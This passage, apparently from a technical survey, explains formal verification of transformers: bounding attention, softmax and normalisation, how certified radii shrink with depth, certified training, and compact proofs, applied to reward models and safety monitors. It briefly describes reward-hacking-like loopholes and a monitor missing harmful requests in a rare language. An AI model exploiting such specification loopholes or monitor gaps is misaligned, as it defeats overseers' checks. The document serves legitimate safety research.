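sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_k

where d_k is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

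pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

The attention block's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by that token's attention weights. A verifier therefore has to bound products and quotients in which both parts vary with the input.

### Products of two uncertain values

Suppose one coordinate q of a query and the matching coordinate k of a key both lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts their product in [−1, 1]. If q and k are the same function of the input, the product is q² and its true range is [0, 1].

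Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for transformers and bounded each product between two planes. If x and y have lower limits lₓ and l_y, then x − lₓ and y − l_y are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y

The upper limits give a second lower plane in the same way, and there are two upper planes. Shi and colleagues used one fixed plane on each side, after proving that no other plane leaves a smaller average gap over the box. But a small average gap doesn't guarantee a good bound. With q = k, their upper plane gives exactly 1, but their lower plane becomes −2q − 1, which falls to −3 at q = 1, worse than the interval bound of −1.

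*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two lower planes in a proportion set by a parameter α between −1 and 1, and does the same with the upper planes. Every mixture has the same average gap, so the verifier can choose α by gradient descent on the final bound, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of its ReLU lines. In the example, the lower plane becomes α(q + k) − 1, and α = 0 gives a bound of −1. No plane can give a better bound, because the product is −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and any plane that stays below it at both corners is at most −1 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

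Huang and colleagues also tried planes that touch a curved lower bound. The curved bound has a smaller average gap than any plane, but for each plane that touches it, some mixture of the two original planes is at least as high everywhere in the box.

Splitting at q = 0 solves the example if the verifier keeps the constraint q = k. Then q and k are both in [0, 1] or both in [−1, 0], so their product is at least 0. GenBaB (2024) extends branch and bound from ReLUs to products and other nonlinear operations.

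A *zonotope* preserves the link between q and k without splitting. It represents each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range over [−1, 1]. If q and k both equal the variable e, their product is e², which lies in [0, 1]. In a real network, q and k each depend on many variables, and every product of two different variables adds a new uncertain term. DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses zonotopes adapted to the ball-shaped regions common in tests on text. According to Huang and colleagues, it is much more efficient than Shi and colleagues' verifier but does not prove more.

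The error in bounding a product depends strongly on the size of the region. The average gap between the product and a bounding plane is the half-width of x's range times the half-width of y's, so halving both ranges divides the error by four. An attention score is the sum of d_k products divided by √d_k. With 64 coordinates and half-widths of 0.01, the average gap in the score is 0.0008. With half-widths of 1 it is 8, and raising one score by 8 multiplies the ratio of its softmax weight to any other by about 3,000.

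### Softmax

Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose values are the single numbers 10 and 12, and each score lies in [−1, 1]. Each weight is then between 0.12 and 0.88. The output is a weighted average of 10 and 12, and its exact range is 10.24 to 11.76. If a verifier multiplies each value by the range of its weight and adds the results, it gets 2.6 to 19.4, because the separate ranges allow weights that don't sum to 1.

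Shi and colleagues build the softmax out of simpler steps: an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential curves upwards, so the line joining its endpoints over the range of possible scores is a valid upper bound, and any tangent is a valid lower bound. The tangent must stay above zero because the verifier later divides by the sum of the exponentials. For a score s in [−1, 1], the tangent at the midpoint is 1 + s, which reaches zero at s = −1. Their rule therefore moves the tangent point from 0 to −0.01. At s = −1, the lower bound on the exponential is then 0.0099, while the true value is 0.37. With two tokens, the upper bound on the reciprocal of the sum rises to about 50, although the reciprocal can never exceed 1.36.

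*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) avoids these intermediate steps by computing the exact extremes of the weighted average over all scores in their ranges. Raising the score of token j moves the average towards vⱼ, so the average is largest when tokens with high values take their upper scores and tokens with low values take their lower scores. To find the dividing line between high and low, the verifier sorts the tokens by value and tries each possible division. For 4,000 tokens, this means about 4,000 candidates instead of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ combinations of upper and lower scores. In the example, the exact range is 10.24 to 11.76.

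Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. In tests on attention models for three sets of small images, their verifier matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation. Any tighter bound has to use information that the ranges leave out, such as the fact that all of a token's scores use the same query. If q ranges over [−1, 1] and both keys equal 1, the two scores are always equal, so both weights are ½ and the output is exactly 11. The score ranges are the same as before, so the bound computed from them is still 10.24 to 11.76.

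A proof can also bound the change in the attention weights, which is a vector of length at most δ/2 when the scores change by a vector of length δ. For two equal scores that may each move by 0.1, this bound is 0.071 and the true maximum is 0.070. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses the bound to build attention networks whose robustness follows from a short calculation, which makes them useful test cases for verifiers. The calculation works only if each token's highest-scoring partner stays the same throughout the region and the classifier starts with a large enough margin. Such bounds become loose over many layers because the proof has to multiply them.

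### Normalisation

RMS normalisation divides each coordinate of a hidden state by the root mean square of all the coordinates. For two coordinates x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0.1, 1], the divisor is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, where it is 0.071. Interval arithmetic divides the largest value of x₁, which is 1, by this smallest divisor and gives an upper bound of 14.1 on the first normalised coordinate. But when x₁ = 1 the divisor is at least 0.71, so the true maximum is 1.41.

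Linear relaxations have the same problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is computed from the square of each coordinate's difference from the mean. When the range of this difference includes zero, Shi and colleagues use 0 as the lower bound on the square. In a large region this happens for many coordinates, so the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero and the bound on the quotient is very large.

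Shi and colleagues measured these limits on small classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. They let the embedding of one word move by up to a radius ε in any direction and searched for the certified radius, the largest ε at which the verifier could still prove that the answer stays the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer. They also trained classifiers with a simplified LayerNorm that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. The table gives the certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest answer-changing word, using average distances.

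| Dataset | Layers | Accuracy, standard / simplified | Certified share, standard | Certified share, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.7% / 91.5% | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 92.0% / 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST | 1 | 83.0% / 83.2% | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 82.5% / 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the certified share hundreds of times smaller, and classifiers of this size work almost as well without it. Shi and colleagues therefore left the division out in their main experiments, so the better results below come from networks that lack one of a language model's hardest operations to verify. A developer can't remove the division from an existing reward model, because the model's weights depend on it.

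Part of the loss is avoidable in principle, because after RMS normalisation and before the learned gains, no coordinate can exceed √d, where d is the number of coordinates. In the two-coordinate example this cap is 1.41, almost exactly the true maximum. For d = 4,096 it is 64, far above a typical value, since the root mean square of the coordinates is 1.

### Residual connections and depth

A residual connection uses the hidden state twice, once directly and once as the block's input. Suppose h lies in [−1, 1] and the block outputs −h/2. The sum is h/2, so the range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic adds the ranges of h and the block's output and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Over 80 such layers, the true range shrinks almost to a point, while the computed range grows by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

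Back-substitution cancels the shared h and avoids this loss. But it still adds a relaxation error in every block, and later blocks amplify the errors of earlier ones. If every layer contributes an error e and increases the existing error by 10%, the total after 80 layers is about 20,000e, compared with 80e without the amplification.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a proof can fail by the second or third layer even in a toy transformer, which had four layers, eight coordinates per hidden state and inputs of four tokens. The method computes a set containing all possible hidden states after each layer, then uses that set as the input to the next layer. For a perturbation of 0.005, it certified 12.5% of one type of query about attention at layer 2 and none at layer 3. For a perturbation of 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

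Replacing the chain of enclosures with a single linear approximation of all the earlier layers recovered every lost case, because errors no longer build up from layer to layer. But the method estimates the approximation's error from 30 sampled points, and a larger error elsewhere in the region would invalidate the certificate. A rigorous bound on the error would require bounding how the slopes of the whole stack vary over the region, which would mean propagating bounds through the same layers.

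Shi and colleagues' results show how depth affects classifiers that do a simple but real task. The radii below are averages over ten test sentences of at most 32 tokens, again with one word perturbed.

| Dataset | Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest answer-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
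| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius by a factor of about 300 to 1,400 with intervals and 1.4 to 3.2 with linear bounds. The distance to the nearest word that changes the answer (last column) hardly changes, so most of the shrinkage comes from the verifier and not from more fragile classifiers. The true limit may be smaller than this distance, because a point between two words might change the answer sooner, so the linear bounds may be tighter than they look. In sentences of at most 16 tokens, the radii are roughly half as large when two words move at once.

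*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that such a radius is useful in practice because it covers every synonym whose embedding lies within it. A radius that reaches no other word's embedding gives no guarantee about substitutions.

### Forward and backward passes through attention

After one attention block, every token's hidden state depends on every token in the input. Pure back-substitution stores coefficients for all pairs of positions, so doubling the length of the text quadruples their number. Shi and colleagues therefore combine forward and backward methods. Inside attention blocks, they carry linear functions of the perturbed words forward. In other blocks, they substitute backward to the nearest attention block, where they insert the functions they have already computed. The number of coefficient matrices then grows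 in proportion to the length of the text, if only a few words are perturbed.

On Yelp classifiers a quarter as wide, the fully forward version certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, the fully backward version 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the hybrid 0.946 in 26 seconds. Forward passes give looser bounds because they add up the absolute values of the weights. In a backward pass, positive and negative contributions can cancel before the verifier computes minimum and maximum values.

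The certified radius also identifies the words a classifier is most sensitive to. SST includes human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. The words with the smallest certified radii had ratings an average of 0.57 from neutral, compared with 0.47 for the words picked by gradients and 0.01 for the words with the largest radii. The same calculation could show whether a reward depends on the content of a response or on a stock phrase, at least in a reward model small enough for the bounds to be informative.

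### The largest networks

Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with networks of the same size, comparing Shi and colleagues' fixed planes with their own tuned mixtures on 60 combinations of sentence and position from Yelp and 50 from SST. The networks and sentences are new, so the radii are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Layers | Radius, fixed planes | Radius, tuned planes | Gain |
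|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 5% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 5% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 9% |
| SST | 1 | 0.466 | 0.468 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.271 | 0.279 | 3% |

In about 85% of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, one of their two new methods certified a larger radius, usually by a few percent. Their introduction claims more, that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. The tuned planes help more in deeper networks, and at a fixed perturbation of 0.3 their advantage in the width of the computed ranges also grew from layer to layer. Each question about a three-layer network takes up to 100 seconds with the tuned planes, compared with up to 21 with the fixed planes, and finding a radius takes about 15 questions.

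The three-layer networks, the largest in either study, have hidden states of 256 coordinates, four attention heads and feed-forward blocks 512 neurons wide. They have about 1.6 million weights, not counting the word embeddings, and an eight-billion-parameter reward model is about 5,000 times as large. The input region is a small ball around the embeddings of one or two words, with the rest of the sentence fixed.

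Neither group tried to verify a pretrained language model. In 2020, Shi and colleagues said BERT was too challenging to verify tightly. In 2026, Huang and colleagues were still citing limits in verification techniques and in their graphics processors. The vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could only partly verify in the 2026 competition are even smaller than these text classifiers.

### A ceiling that holds for every text

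One bound on a whole reward model doesn't loosen with depth, namely the ellipsoid bound from the section on linear heads. If the normalisation adds no constant, the reward is (γ⊙w)·u + b, where u is the normalised hidden state before the learned gains γ and has length at most √d. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

|r| ≤ √d · ‖γ⊙w‖ + |b|

In the earlier example, with d = 4,096 and ‖γ⊙w‖ = 1, the limit is 64 + |b|. A verifier can use this limit in place of any wider range from the backbone.

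The reward reaches this ceiling only if u points exactly along γ⊙w. If the direction of u were random, the reward would have a standard deviation of 1 around b, so the ceiling would be 64 standard deviations above b. The bound allows the rewards of two responses to the same prompt to differ by up to 128, but under the Bradley–Terry formula a difference of 10 already means a preference probability of 99.995%. Scaling down the weights would lower the ceiling, but it would shrink all differences between rewards by the same factor.

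The same reasoning applies inside the network, because in most current language models each attention block also takes a normalised vector as input. Suppose d_k = 128 and the matrices that produce queries and keys never lengthen a vector. Every score is then within 4,096/√128 ≈ 362 of zero, for any text and at any depth. Scores in that range still allow the softmax to put almost all its weight on any token, so the bounds, though finite, give almost no information about what the block does.

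### Would better provers be enough?

Supporters of *provably safe AI* want AI systems to take consequential actions only with a machine-checked proof that a safety requirement holds. Some of them expect such proofs to start from interval enclosures, tightened by splitting the intervals and tracking correlations, with increasingly capable AI theorem provers completing the proofs. They admit that plain intervals can be far too wide, but they see this as a fault of one simple method and think a good prover would find the true bound. Sceptics answer that for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters running in 8-bit arithmetic, the bounds would be too wide to prove anything useful, and that the number of possible correlations grows exponentially.

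The measurements support the sceptics on plain intervals. If each layer divided the certified radius by 300, as in the best case above, the radius for a 32-layer network would be below 10⁻⁸⁰. Linear bounds give a much larger radius, but it may still be too small. If it halved with each layer after the third, it would be about 10⁻¹⁰ at layer 32, whereas storing an embedding coordinate of 0.01 in bfloat16 introduces an error of up to 0.00003. Three layers are weak evidence for such an extrapolation. Wider networks and real normalisation would probably shrink the radius further, while training a network to be verifiable could increase it.

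Running time is a smaller obstacle than loose bounds. Huang and colleagues say that the computation their method needs grows with the square of the number of neurons. A backbone with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state has roughly 170 times as many neurons per token as their three-layer network, so a run that takes 100 seconds on their network would take about a month on the backbone for a text of the same length. A developer with enough memory might accept that for an important property, but the bounds would probably be too loose to give any result except "unknown".

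The supporters are right that a loose bound doesn't show that the true range is wide. In the examples above, the interval for the softmax output was about eleven times as wide as the exact range, and a better algorithm found the exact range. But nobody has shown that such improvements can keep bounds tight as models get deeper. Exact verification is also NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks, so a stronger prover is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

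A prover can't prove a false property, and most of the properties for the small safeNLP classifiers were false. Rounding may create more counterexamples. Supporters argue that enclosures can cover hardware whose results vary from run to run, because every number format has precise rules. Sceptics reply that someone who controlled the order of additions could really steer a large model, in which case the true range is wide and no valid proof could narrow it. In a common 8-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by up to 12.5%, so a tiny change in a sum can shift a stored activation by that much. Treating these shifts as random would give much narrower ranges, but only a statistical guarantee.

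Some supporters of formal verification accept that bounding a transformer directly may be the wrong approach. They would have an unverified model write a simpler program or controller and a proof that it meets a given requirement, and a small trusted checker would check the proof. This works where someone can state the requirement formally, such as that a program must not read outside its memory. It is of little use for a reward model, which developers train on human choices because they have no formal statement of what people prefer.

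## Models trained or analysed to make proofs easier

Verification usually starts from a finished network that was trained without proofs in mind. To make verification easier, developers can build helpful structure into the network during training, or researchers can look for structure in the trained weights and base the proof on it.

### Certified training

Ordinary training lowers the loss at each example. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss in a region around each example. For a reward model, suppose the input vectors of a pair of responses may vary within some region, and let g be a proved lower limit on the gap r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) there. The loss falls as the gap widens, so

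worst loss in the region ≤ −log σ(g)

Suppose the reward gap is 2 at the recorded inputs, its true minimum over the region is 1, and interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −2. The ordinary loss is 0.13, the worst loss is 0.31 and the certified loss is 2.13. Gradient descent can reduce the certified loss by widening the true gap or by bringing the lower limit closer to the true minimum. Once the lower limit exceeds 0, the preference order holds throughout the region. For a monitor, the same method uses the lower limit on the logit for harmful examples and the upper limit for harmless ones.

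The two-neuron network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a maximum of 2 for inputs in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives 4 because it bounds each neuron separately, although x₂ pushes them in opposite directions. The network ReLU(2x₁) has the same maximum, and interval arithmetic finds it exactly, but at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 this network outputs 0 while the original outputs 1. Certified training favours weights that don't rely on such cancellation, which tightens the bounds but restricts what the network can learn.

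Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet training on them gives the best results. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) attributes this to tighter bounds producing loss surfaces that are less smooth and harder to optimise. MTL-IBP, one of the best recent methods, averages the interval-based loss with the loss at the worst input an attack can find. This average may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but verification remains sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

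The table gives Mao and colleagues' results for one image-classifier architecture, in percent. The perturbation is the largest change allowed to each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The comparison method, adversarial training, trains on inputs found by attacks and computes no bounds.

| Dataset and perturbation | Accuracy, standard training | Adversarial training: accuracy / withstands attacks / proved | MTL-IBP: accuracy / withstands attacks / proved |
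|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 / 93.8 / about 0 | 98.7 / 94.6 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 88.7 / 72.4 / about 0 | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 78.7 / 35.9 / about 0 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / about 0 | 36.0 / 28.5 / 27.7 |

The zeros are based on ten images per setting, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them within 1,000 seconds. The difference is still large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained by the two methods withstand attacks about equally often, but the verifier can prove robustness only for those trained with MTL-IBP. Their ordinary accuracy is 24 points lower than with adversarial training and 37 points lower than with standard training.

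These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method's trade-off between accuracy and proofs got worse. They also found that careful tuning makes older methods much more competitive. At 8/255, plain interval training is still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy has priority, and they conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled. Cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the best trade-offs unchanged.

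A pretrained language model has not been trained to make proofs easier. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes that interval bounds work reasonably well in robust training but fail to certify classically trained networks.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

A function f is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving the input a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. If a monitor's logit exceeds its threshold by a margin m, the monitor therefore flags every input closer than

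m / L

A linear head has Lipschitz constant L = ‖w‖, which gives the same distance to the decision boundary as in the section on linear heads. For a reward model, L limits how much the reward can rise near a known response. If the inputs for both responses in a pair can move, the preference order holds as long as each moves less than gap/(2L), where gap is the difference between their original rewards.

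The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If we measure distance in the two-neuron network by the largest change in either input, each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, while the true constant is 2. Since f is 0 at the centre of the box and every other point is at most 1 away, the product proves only that f ≤ 4, the same bound that interval arithmetic gives. The true constant proves that f ≤ 2.

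Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, apply this idea to text classifiers. They measure distance by the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Their networks turn characters into vectors, apply convolutional layers, add up the results over all positions and finish with a linear layer. The constant for the margin between two classes is

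G = (distance between the classes' weight vectors) × (product of the convolution constants) × M

Here M is the most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors. It equals the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. A convolution combines several neighbouring vectors using a separate matrix for each position, so its constant is at most the sum of those matrices' norms. The certified number of edits is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 5 and G = 2, no two edits can change the prediction.

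Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained classifiers with this constant held at 1. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles, they certified correct predictions for 38.80% of articles under one edit, such as a typing error, and 13.93% under two. For about three fifths of the articles, the classifier was either wrong or had no certificate against one edit. The certificate needs one run of the network, while an earlier method may need tens of thousands, and verification was four to seven orders of magnitude faster.

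Papers on word substitutions report higher figures, but these are not comparable with those for AG-News, because replacing words and editing characters allow different sets of texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds how much the output can vary with the input and minimises these bounds during training. It reports 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews, about 16.7% above interval-based training. *S-GBT* (2026) also limits how much the gradients vary, and reports 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% above the earlier method.

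The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can become very large in a deep transformer. If each of 32 residual layers adds a block with a constant of 0.5, each layer's constant can be 1.5 and the product is about 430,000. A margin of 5 then gives a certified radius of about 0.00001. Standard attention has no finite constant over all inputs, because the effect of changing a key grows with the size of the query. Normalising the hidden states before attention limits the size of the queries, but when hidden states are close to zero, small changes in them can cause large changes in the normalised output.

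### Networks that are monotone in chosen inputs

If a function never falls when any of its inputs rises, its minimum over a box is at the corner where every input takes its lowest value, and its maximum is at the opposite corner. Two ordinary evaluations then give the exact range, however deep the network is:

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

A network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. A linear head is also monotone in each coordinate, rising or falling according to the sign of that coordinate's weight, so its worst corner is easy to find.

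A network can be easier to verify even if it is monotonic in only some of its inputs. The output of the two-neuron network never decreases as x₁ increases, so its maximum over the box occurs at x₁ = 1. The inputs to the two neurons are then 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂. Neither can be negative, so both ReLUs are linear, x₂ cancels, and f = 2. This proves that f ≤ 2.5 without any splitting.

The constraint suits inputs with a clear meaning. For example, when a monitor combines several detectors, a rise in one detector's score should never lower the monitor's overall suspicion score. The Anthropic system from the first section satisfies this because it adds its two logits with positive weights. If the probe's logit were proven to be at least 2 and the classifier's at least 0 throughout a region, the final logit would be at least 0.55 × 2 = 1.1. In a reward model that combines scores for accuracy and clarity,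 the constraint could guarantee that a higher accuracy score never lowers the reward.

The coordinates of a hidden state have no natural direction in which the output should increase. Forcing the output of a multi-layer head to increase with every coordinate could prevent the head from learning that one feature changes the meaning of another. For example, a chemical's name may be suspicious in a recipe but harmless on a safety label.

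A Lipschitz limit can also produce monotonicity. If g changes by at most L per unit change in xᵢ, then g(x) + L·xᵢ never falls as xᵢ rises. g can still have negative weights, but the added term has to be large enough to outweigh any effect of xᵢ that g learns.

### Provable but useless

A monitor whose logit is always 3 gives every text a score of 0.95. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, it is monotone in every input, and interval arithmetic finds its exact range. With a threshold of 0.8, it provably flags every harmful text, but it also flags every harmless one. Similarly, a constant reward satisfies any upper bound above its value but gives a policy no training signal.

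Certified accuracy alone can fail to reveal that a model gives the same output for every input. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has a certified accuracy of 99.9%. Developers therefore need separate figures for harmful and harmless exchanges. For a reward model, they need to require that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones, which a constant reward cannot satisfy.

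In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested training models to be easier to verify, but warned of a less obvious version of this problem: the training can lead to degenerate solutions that exploit loopholes in a learned specification. Suppose the specification uses a second model to label harmful texts, and that model misses harmful requests in a rare language. A monitor trained to match its labels can satisfy the specification on every input and still let those requests through. Leike and colleagues compare such loopholes to reward hacking and propose the same remedy, updating the specification with user feedback throughout training.

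### Compact proofs from knowledge of the weights

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a model's algorithm to shorten proofs about its performance. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task called Max-of-K with K = 4. Each transformer has one attention layer with one head, hidden states of 32 coordinates, and no feed-forward block or normalisation. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

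The aim was to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. Unlike the certificates in earlier sections, such a proof covers every possible input but allows some errors.

The transformers solve the task in two steps. The last token attends more to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. The attention head then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 31, the number 31 receives about 77% of the attention, and the output is 31. A direct path from the last token to the output bypasses attention and has little influence.

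Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. Brute force uses none of it and runs the model on every sequence. The "cubic" strategy relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If a mixture of smaller numbers leads the model to a wrong answer, replacing them all with the most misleading one would too, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The faster "sub-cubic" strategies also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

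| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications, with a cruder error bound | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five points. Reducing the operations by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

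"Separating averages" reduces the looseness, familiar from earlier sections, that comes from bounding terms separately when they share a variable. Suppose we want the minimum of −y + (y + z), with y in [0, 10] and z in [0, 0.1]. Minimising −y and y + z separately gives −10, because it uses two different values of y. Averaged over z, the second term is y + 0.05. Moving this average to the first term cancels y and leaves 0.05. The remainder, z − 0.05, is at least −0.05, so the new bound is 0, which is the true minimum. The trick works when most of a term's variation comes from the shared variable, the kind of fact interpretability can provide.

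The quality of the explanation also affects the bound. Some proof strategies replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. For proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models where this replacement was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any other method.

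### Errors without known structure

The simplified table of scores has a small error when the proof first multiplies out the exact matrices that produce it. Gross and colleagues also tried to avoid that multiplication by simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification left only a small error, but the proof had to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The error bound was therefore orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They call this problem *compounding structureless errors* and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not add up in practice.

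As with the reward ceiling in the previous section, the worst case is an error that lines up with the weights. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, its effect is 64 times the typical effect of an error of the same size in a random direction. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the error does not line up with the weights.

Researchers have since extended compact proofs to networks that learned modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of the group-operation networks gave tighter bounds at the same proof length. The paper then tackles a practical obstacle, which is that someone had to write each proof by hand. It uses a *crosscoder*, a small auxiliary network that describes the activations at all layers with one shared set of features. If εₗ bounds the error of this description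 after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and tₗ is the error the layer adds. If the constants stay above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, like the relaxation errors in the previous section.

The paper derives a training penalty for the crosscoder from the part of tₗ that arises when several features act on the same neuron. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the penalty raised the strongest feature's share of the total feature strength at each neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The penalty reduces one term of the error, but the bound for the full model remains vacuous, and only the bounds for individual feed-forward layers are informative.

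### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the work of Gross and colleagues, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to its behaviour. Proving that no hidden pattern exists is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though that is the natural guess.

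A *heuristic explanation* makes such guesses explicitly. It assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone identifies a connection, then revises the estimate. For the Max-of-K model, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits were, but unlike a proved lower limit, they can be too high.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The Gaussian formula from the section on linear heads fails after a ReLU, so the algorithm describes each layer's distribution with *cumulants*, which are the means, the covariances and further terms that measure departures from a Gaussian shape. It updates them layer by layer without running the network on any inputs. Tracking more cumulants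 reduces the error in sufficiently wide networks but takes more computation.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The results on rare events are the most relevant to monitoring. The algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, which would usually contain no such event.

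An estimate like this could indicate how often a monitor misses harmful text, but like the statistical guarantees in the first section, it holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues also leave trained weights, which are not random, as an open problem.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to solve simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Even networks this small are hard to understand. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In a model with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, researchers worked out what five of the neurons do, but could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy as well as sampling does.

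### A provable head on an ordinary backbone

For a linear reward head on a frozen backbone, certified training is exact and cheap. Let m be the centre of a box of differences between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and let eᵢ be half its width in coordinate i. The worst loss over the box is

−log σ( w·m − Σ|wᵢ|eᵢ )

In the example from the section on reward differences, the smallest gap over the box was 0.5, so the worst loss is 0.47, compared with 0.37 at the centre. This value is exact, so training can lower the true worst loss directly. A small nonlinear head could use certified training with interval bounds, or could be constrained to be monotonic where its inputs have a clear meaning.

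None of this limits how far a change in the text can move the hidden state. To extend the guarantee to text, developers would have to retrain the backbone so that its bounds stay tight, and the image results suggest that this could reduce accuracy substantially. A less accurate backbone would misrank more responses, and training a policy on those rankings would reinforce the errors. Analysing the existing backbone would avoid this loss of accuracy, but an eight-billion-parameter model is about 19 million times as large as the AlgZoo model that researchers still can't fully explain.

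## Guarantees about sets of texts: edits, enumeration and sampling

A proof over a region of vectors covers a rephrased prompt only if that prompt's vector lies inside the region, which the geometry does not ensure. Researchers have tried to build the region from actual rephrasings. They have also stated guarantees directly about texts, such as every text an attacker can make by adding up to 20 tokens to a given prompt.

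### Boxes around rephrased sentences

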